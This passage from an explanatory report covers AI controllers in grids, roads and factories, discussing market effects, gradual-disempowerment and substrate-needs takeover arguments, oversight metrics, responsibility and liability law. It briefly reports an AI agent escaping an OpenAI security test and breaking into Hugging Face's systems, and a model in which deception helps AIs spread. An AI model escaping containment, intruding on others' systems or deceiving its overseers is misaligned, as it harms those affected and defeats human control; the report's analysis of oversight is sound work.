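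The median effect on the price was $1.28 per megawatt-hour, and consumers paid about $5.5 million more a year. That is modest for a national market, but the number of batteries is growing quickly. The estimate assumes that all other bids would have stayed the same. Eschenbaum also assumes, but did not measure, that owners rarely override the software. Nobody can tell from the bids alone how the software came to act this way.

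This finding applies directly to physical control, because a battery's bid determines when it runs. If the battery holds back power in the evening, another plant has to supply it. The finding does not apply to protection relays or robot arms, which don't set prices. The extra profit went to the batteries' owners, so the finding shows software weakening competition between companies at consumers' expense, not the grid coming to serve the machines.

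### Models that prefer model-written text

In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave language models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to choose. They showed each pair in both orders. Their 2025 version used five models, 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries.

Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices from that version. The models chose products described by GPT-4 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The order of the options also decided about 40% of the items in a typical run with the necessary records. Because the models saw both orders, this effect pushes the results towards 50%, so it is more likely to hide a preference than to create one.

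The evidence of bias is clearest for products. In the 2024 version, research assistants also preferred GPT-4's abstracts about 60% of the time, so GPT-4 may have written better abstracts. Žatuchin found no sign that models favour their own text over other models' text (the estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6), so the models seem to favour a common style of writing.

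The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and relays don't process written text. The nearest equivalent in infrastructure is an assistant like the one the California grid operator is trying out, which checks requests to take equipment out of service. If such an assistant flagged plainly written requests more often than polished ones, some repairs might be delayed. The operator could test for this by submitting the same requests in both styles.

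A physical controller could also favour machines because it was given a poor proxy objective. Suppose ten driverless cars clear a junction in 15 seconds, while ten cars with human drivers need 20 because people react more slowly. A traffic signal that maximises cars per minute may then give longer green lights to lanes with more driverless cars. A limit on how long anyone waits would reduce the harm.

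### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI trying to seize power. Their argument has six claims:

1. Large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
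3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. For example, a rich industry can influence the laws that regulate it and then grow richer.
6. If several systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

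Kulveit and colleagues support the second claim with history. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and governments funded by oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens. Control room staff have a similar influence over infrastructure because they can refuse a dangerous order or go on strike, and automating the control room would remove this check.

The fifth claim also has precedents, such as the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence policy and public attitudes. The third and sixth are forecasts. Machines have never replaced human work on that scale, so we can't tell from history whether people would find other ways to keep their influence.

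### The substrate-needs argument

Forrest Landry developed a more extreme argument, which Remmelt Ellen has helped to explain to AI safety researchers. It is called substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the physical material that a machine or living thing is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, limits it to machines that can maintain themselves indefinitely without people. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets out nine steps about a superintelligent AI of this kind:

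1. No system can fully sense, predict and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that it cannot foresee.
3. Some of these effects lead parts of the system to favour growth more than the system intended.
4. Evolutionary selection favours those parts over the ones that serve the original goals.
5. Protecting the original goals from this pressure takes more control than any system can have.
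6. Goals that best meet the parts' own needs gradually replace the rest.
7. Electronic machines and living things need incompatible conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines can outcompete living things.
9. The machines therefore keep expanding and eventually destroy all life as a side effect, whatever values they started with.

The summary illustrates the seventh step with computer chips, which are made using temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. It illustrates the third and sixth steps with cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that start to grow out of control, but one that escapes can kill the whole body.

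Readers who debated the summary largely agreed that the argument depends most on its fifth step, whose proof the summary leaves to other work. One reader objected that engineers already keep failure rates low in very complicated systems by using backups that cancel small errors before they build up. A supporter of the argument replied that backups work well when the code stays fixed, but self-learning machinery would keep changing and would have to control its effects across a whole economy.

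That reply is a fair warning about controllers that keep learning in service, but it applies much less to a frozen controller that engineers replace only after testing. The argument also does not describe any current grid, road or factory, because people still make the chips, repair the lines and change the brakes.

### Objections to the idea of a steady drift

One objection is that people set the machines' objectives. Engineers choose the grid's target frequency, and a controller doesn't change it by performing well. This objection is strong for a single controller with a fixed target, but weaker for many controllers together, because the Australian battery owners also chose their own goals and their software still protected their rivals' profits. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect that the whole system could drift even if each AI followed its instructions.

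Another objection is that people fight back. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out conflict, organised opposition and changes of public mood. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving is a small example of this. But regulators can be slow. More than two years after the first large data-centre disconnection in Virginia, the standards for these sites were still awaiting approval. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies have more reason to get round a restriction the more it costs them.

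Competition for customers should help too. A warehouse laid out so badly for people that orders arrive late will lose business. This protection is weaker on a grid, because most households can't switch to another set of wires. The Australian evidence also suggests that shared software can weaken competition even between separate owners.

The biggest gap in the argument that infrastructure comes to suit the machines is the lack of evidence for selection. For selection to pull infrastructure away from people, controllers must differ, someone or something must copy them, and those that serve people less well must spread faster. Companies now decide which controllers to copy, mostly on cost and performance. That could favour the buyer over the public, as with any other product, but it does not favour the controller's own growth. Krueger and colleagues did produce an unwanted selection effect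 in training, but in a simulation they had designed to allow it.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models what selection would do if it took hold. In the model, the AIs' ability to reproduce need not increase over time, and can fall to zero, unless further conditions hold. If both real usefulness and deception help an AI to reproduce, both evolve. The paper suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement to decide which AIs to copy. A grid company would then choose controllers by measured voltage and outages, not by how convincing operators find their explanations.

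*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models what happens when people restrict AI systems that seem to act for themselves. The restrictions can make it advantageous for an AI to serve people, but only while they remain in place. The model does not show that AI systems in real infrastructure are being selected in this way.

### What an overseer could measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking broad signs that people have lost influence, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes. A regulator responsible for a grid, a road network or a factory can measure more specific signs.

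The simplest check is to see whose power the controller cuts first. The invented figures below compare each group's share of the electricity cut over a year with its share of normal demand.

| Customers | Share of demand | Share of electricity cut | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |
| Data centres | 20% | 5% | 0.25 |
| Other businesses | 30% | 25% | 0.83 |

A low ratio can be fair. Hospitals should have one, and a data centre may have paid for a more secure supply. The regulator should compare the ratios with priorities that people set beforehand, and ask for an explanation if the ratios move away from those priorities over several years.

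Override rates show how often people still change the controller's decisions. A falling rate may mean that the controller has improved or that its operators have stopped checking. To find out which, the operators' employer can plant proposals it knows are bad among the real ones, while blocking them from reaching any equipment. If operators catch 45 of 50 in the first year and 30 of 50 in the third, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Measuring overrides requires good logs, and Wilden reports that AI output that nobody can audit is already limiting wider use by utilities.

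Drills can show whether people could still run the system without the controller. A grid company could return one district to conventional control on a quiet day and record how long the handover takes and how well staff hold the voltage. A warehouse could stop its robots for a shift and count the orders people fill. If they fill 60% of the usual number one year and 20% three years later, the warehouse has become much more dependent on its robots. The cause may be lost skill or a new layout that people can't work in, and training would not fix the layout.

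The regulator should measure concentration by software supplier as well as by owner. If four of ten equal-sized, separately owned batteries use the same bidding software, its supplier controls 40% of the capacity, even though the market looks competitive by ownership. That share is above the level at which Eschenbaum found that batteries' bids protected their rivals' profits.

A regulator can keep a list of rule changes that make a controller's task easier. Each entry should record who asked for the change, who bears the burden, and whether the supplier could have changed the controller instead. A single change, such as a longer reconnection delay, means little by itself. If the list shows ten years of changes in which customers or workers adapted and the suppliers never did, the rules have come to suit the controllers.

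## Settling who is responsible for the decisions

When a controller that acts without human review causes harm, "who is responsible?" can mean four things: who caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, who pays for it, and who must explain it. Much of the disagreement about responsibility for machines comes from treating these as one question. Suppose a learned controller disconnects a district by mistake and a supermarket's frozen food spoils. The controller's command caused the loss, and the grid company had a duty to prevent it. The supermarket's insurer may pay for it, and perhaps only the software supplier can explain what happened.

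### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the things a learning machine does. In his view, people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, so whoever uses it as described controls it and is responsible for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

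This rule does not work for machines that learn in service, because no manual can describe behaviour that a machine has yet to acquire. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. Some errors are also a normal part of reinforcement learning, not a flaw in the product. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

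The argument is weaker for a controller that stops learning before release, because engineers can test it first. They may not be able to predict a particular mistake, but they can estimate how often mistakes will happen and limit the damage. Even when a controller keeps learning, someone decided to let it and set its limits. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without an adequate warning, but treats this as a separate question. For grids, cars and robots it is the main question, since the people who deploy a controller know that it will sometimes be wrong.

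### Nobody responsible, or too many people

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a harm many people are responsible for should not be confused with one that nobody is responsible for. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium in 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights to warn the captain. Several people clearly deserved some of the blame, though it was hard to say how much each deserved.

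Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people. On this view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. The main example is a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver may not deserve blame but still owes the parents an explanation, and would insult them by calling the death bad luck and walking away. If the lorry drives itself, its programmers, testers and interface designers could all owe the parents an explanation, even if none of them deserves blame.

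Other philosophers deny that the careful driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgement. Kiener admits that the argument for answerability is not a "knockdown" one. Even if it succeeds, it shows only who must explain a harm. Matthias was mainly asking whom society may blame or make liable, and there could be no such person even when many people must explain the harm.

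*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* also denies that the technology creates a gap, whereas *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome. The second view is appealing in the case of load shedding, where some customers lose power whatever the controller chooses, and blaming an operator for the choice would achieve little. The people who set the priorities beforehand should still have to explain them.

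### Blame on the nearest person

The public often blames whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish draws the idea from well-known accidents. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off cooling pumps that should have stayed on. The press blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which was misleading. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

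Certification can make this outcome more likely. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot is not at fault under the rules, even if few people could have managed the handover.

Operators are not wrongly blamed after every accident. In the 1980s, software faults in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that operators are most at risk of misplaced blame after a sudden, highly publicised accident when they seem to have had a chance to intervene. These case studies examine public perception in America, so they show that misplaced blame occurs, but not how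 often it occurs or who is legally liable.

The same risk applies to the remote agent who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. The agent made a mistake, but other people designed the question, the video feed and the rule that allowed a safely stopped car to drive on based on the agent's answer.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to supervise the software. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software recorded.

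| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | It detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and ignored her earlier movements each time the label changed. |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and began a programmed one-second delay before any hard braking. |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. |

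Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The driver received no alert during that second. The software was also set not to brake hard merely to reduce the harm from a crash it could no longer prevent. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

A rough calculation shows what these rules may have cost. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres a second, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. With steady braking at that limit, the car would have reached the same point at

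√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres a second

or about 18 miles an hour. The real improvement would have been smaller, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber also limited how abruptly the software could apply them.

While the car was moving, the driver had spent about a third of the time looking down towards the centre console. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They named the driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

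The legal consequences were much less evenly spread. Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Fortune (2019) reported that the company settled with Herzberg's family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The defence argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put one employee in the car instead of two.

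The Tempe crash offers little support for a responsibility gap. Engineers wrote the one-second delay and the braking rule, and Uber chose to disable the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. These were all human decisions that someone could explain. The case fits Elish's account better, because only the driver faced prosecution although Uber had created a job that people are known to do badly. But the driver could have prevented the death. Blaming the driver was reasonable, and would have been fairer if the company had faced comparable scrutiny in court.

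### Investigations that do not assign liability

The NTSB determines the "probable cause" of an accident but does not assign fault, and American law bars its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. This makes it easier for companies to cooperate with investigators, but leaves injured people to prove their claims separately.

The inquiry into the Iberian blackout likewise explained the event and left liability to national authorities. Its findings show why a company that helped cause a blackout may not be liable for it. A plant whose protection settings were permitted but poorly suited to the wider grid may have contributed as much as one whose settings broke the rules, yet breached no duty. Spain's grid operator blamed power stations for failing to control voltage, while the power companies blamed the operator for scheduling too few stations. A court can accept the whole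 technical account and still have to decide which of these failures breached a duty and how much of the loss each caused.

### The law on products and factory machines

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive sets out who pays for damage caused by defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If a robot injures someone because of a defective decision that no person made, its manufacturer is liable, as it would be for a defective brake. The supplier of a defective component, including software, is also liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

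This closes much of Matthias's gap in law. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective, and a manufacturer that controls the updates can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale. The manufacturer still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence. The directive doesn't cover purely commercial losses, so the supermarket with the spoiled food would need another legal route.

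The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets out who must prevent harm. The manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, and an independent body must check safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified part or machine. A software change can count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer had not planned for it and it creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk enough to require new protective measures.

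### The law on grids and other infrastructure

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems used as safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen describe duties that last for the system's whole life, including incident reporting and, where relevant, built-in limits that the system cannot override. Under the Act, the company that supplies the system answers for its design and documentation, the company that uses it must monitor it and assign competent people to oversee it, and neither can pass these duties to the software.

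These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. Companies should check the Act's current consolidated text before planning around these dates.

The Act does not cover every automatic system in a power grid. Its preamble describes infrastructure safety components as systems that protect people or equipment but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A learned monitor that protects a substation would probably qualify, while the learned controller that keeps the voltage steady every day might not. A relay that follows only rules written by people does not count as AI under the Act. The Act punishes breaches but does not compensate victims, who must rely on product liability or national law.

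In the United States, the companies registered with NERC are responsible for keeping the high-voltage grid reliable. A company that balances an area must keep its area control error within limits, whether a person or automatic generation control sends the commands. If a circuit breaker opens and the protection system may have acted wrongly, the breaker's owner generally has 120 days to find out whether the system did. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day, but they do not compensate people who lost power. The terms of electricity service often allow claims for outages only if the utility was grossly negligent.

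### The law on roads

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how an approved car drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid request. If the journey needs no such person, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold or falsify important safety information, and senior managers can be personally liable. Under an earlier law, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

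The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The immunity would not have protected the driver in Tempe, because it covers only approved self-driving cars and Uber's car was a prototype under test.

California had a more basic problem, because its traffic tickets were for drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The state's motor vehicle department can use the notice when deciding whether to restrict a company's permit, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Unlike a human driver's ticket, the notice carries no automatic fine.

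### Records that make an explanation possible

None of these laws helps much if nobody can find out what the controller did. A useful record of a decision contains at least five things:

- the inputs the controller received, including missing or delayed ones
- the exact version of the software and its settings
- the command it issued
- what the runtime monitor did, and whether the equipment obeyed
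- the time of each event, from clocks that agree

A small clock error can make a cause appear to follow its effect. If a relay's clock is half a second fast, a disconnection that caused a voltage rise may appear to have happened after it. After the North American blackout of August 2003, investigators spent much time putting badly synchronised records in order. NERC now requires the clocks on certain grid recorders to be accurate to within two milliseconds.

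With the inputs and the software version, engineers can rerun a frozen controller and check that it issues the same command. They can then change one input at a time. If correcting a single sensor reading stops a voltage controller from ordering more reactive power, they have found a large part of the explanation without having to interpret the trained network. For a controller that learns in service, they need a copy saved just before the event.

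Storage is a weak excuse on the grid. The frequency controller that Shamseldein simulated takes in about 700 measurements ten times a second. At four bytes each, they fill

700 × 4 × 10 × 86,400 ≈ 2.4 gigabytes a day

which a cheap drive could hold for more than a year. A car's cameras produce far more, so a car may have to keep full recordings only around sudden braking, collisions and requests for help. It then needs a broad set of triggers, to catch mistakes that the software does not notice.

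The EU Machinery Regulation requires such records. Machines must be able to keep logs of changes to safety software for five years after each upload, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. Under the AI Act, suppliers and users of high-risk systems generally have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for faults like those in ERCOT's dispatch data, some of which could go unnoticed for longer.

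An expert whom Wilden quoted in October 2026 said that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's decisions. If that is right, most are far from meeting this standard. This is one person's judgement, but regulators have similar worries. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reported that the state's Public Service Commission, in an order dated 17 September, gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for governing AI.

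The commission's concerns include invented outputs, configuration errors, cyberattacks and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. The order, as quoted in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, defines AI as any machine-based system that can make decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by people. Read literally, this could include an ordinary protection relay, so utilities may interpret it differently. An inventory is a sensible first step, but a utility with an accurate one could still be unable to explain a particular command. The commission could test for this by choosing ten past commands at random and asking for the full record of each.

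With good logs, investigators can reconstruct even a very long chain of machine decisions. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes an AI agent that escaped from an OpenAI security test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. No person had directed each action, but OpenAI had told the agent to look for ways to break into systems, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

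More broadly, DeBardeleben argues that the threat of punishment can restrain a human operator before a decision but cannot restrain software. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around the software, so their liability has to lead them to set limits and keep records before anything goes wrong, or it will matter only afterwards. DeBardeleben also argues that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. In a substation, this means that a separate device should keep the log, so that a faulty controller can't corrupt the record of its own actions.

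### A robot injury after an update

Suppose an integrator, a company that assembles robots into working installations, delivers the packing cell described earlier to an EU factory in February 2027. The arm comes from one manufacturer and the learned gripping software from another. In June, the integrator installs an update and raises the arm's speed limit from 1 to 1.5 metres a second so the cell can pack more boxes, but nobody measures the stopping distance again. Two weeks later, a worker walks in to clear a jam and the arm breaks the worker's wrist.

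The scanner still triggers a stop at 1.20 metres. At the old speed the required distance was 1.09 metres. If the arm brakes at the same rate as before, it now takes 0.45 seconds to stop and travels 0.34 metres while braking, so the required distance is

1.6 × 0.55 + 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.34 + 0.20 ≈ 1.57 metres

The scanner therefore triggers the stop 37 centimetres too late. The cell's log shows the following:

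| Time after detection | Record |
|---|---|
| 0.00 s | The scanner detects a person at 1.20 metres. The arm is moving at 1.5 metres a second under the June software. |
| 0.10 s | The safety controller orders a stop, and braking begins. |
| 0.36 s | A force sensor records contact. |
| 0.55 s | The arm is stationary. |

The scanner, safety controller and brakes worked as specified. The change history shows that the integrator's technician raised the speed limit but did not change the scanner's distance.

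The integrator therefore bears the most responsibility. It became the manufacturer of the finished machine when it assembled the cell. Because it controlled the June update, it can't defend itself by arguing that the cell was safe in February. The worker can claim compensation from the integrator without proving that it was careless. The integrator also has to explain why it did not repeat the risk assessment.

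The arm's maker is probably not liable, since the arm braked as its manual said it would. That would change if the manual had understated the stopping distance at the higher speed and the integrator had relied on it.

The software supplier's liability depends on who raised the speed limit. If the integrator chose the new limit, the gripping software was not at fault. But if the supplier raised it in an update without disclosing the change, the software may be a defective component, and the worker could claim from either company. The two companies could then dispute who bears the cost. The integrator would still have to explain why gripping software could change a safety setting.

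The employer has its own duty to provide safe equipment and training. It should have asked for a new stopping test before letting anyone back into the cell. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance would normally pay for the worker's treatment, and the worker usually could not sue the employer. The insurer could then try to recover its costs from the integrator. If the factory's own technicians had raised the speed without the integrator's agreement, the employer might have taken on the manufacturer's duties.

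The log shows that the worker whose wrist was broken did what the cell's designers expected people to do, at the walking speed they had allowed for. The first account of the accident might mention only that the worker had walked into a running cell, which would be true but would put the blame on the worker. If the integrator refused a court order to hand over the log, the court would have to presume that the cell was defective unless the integrator could prove otherwise.
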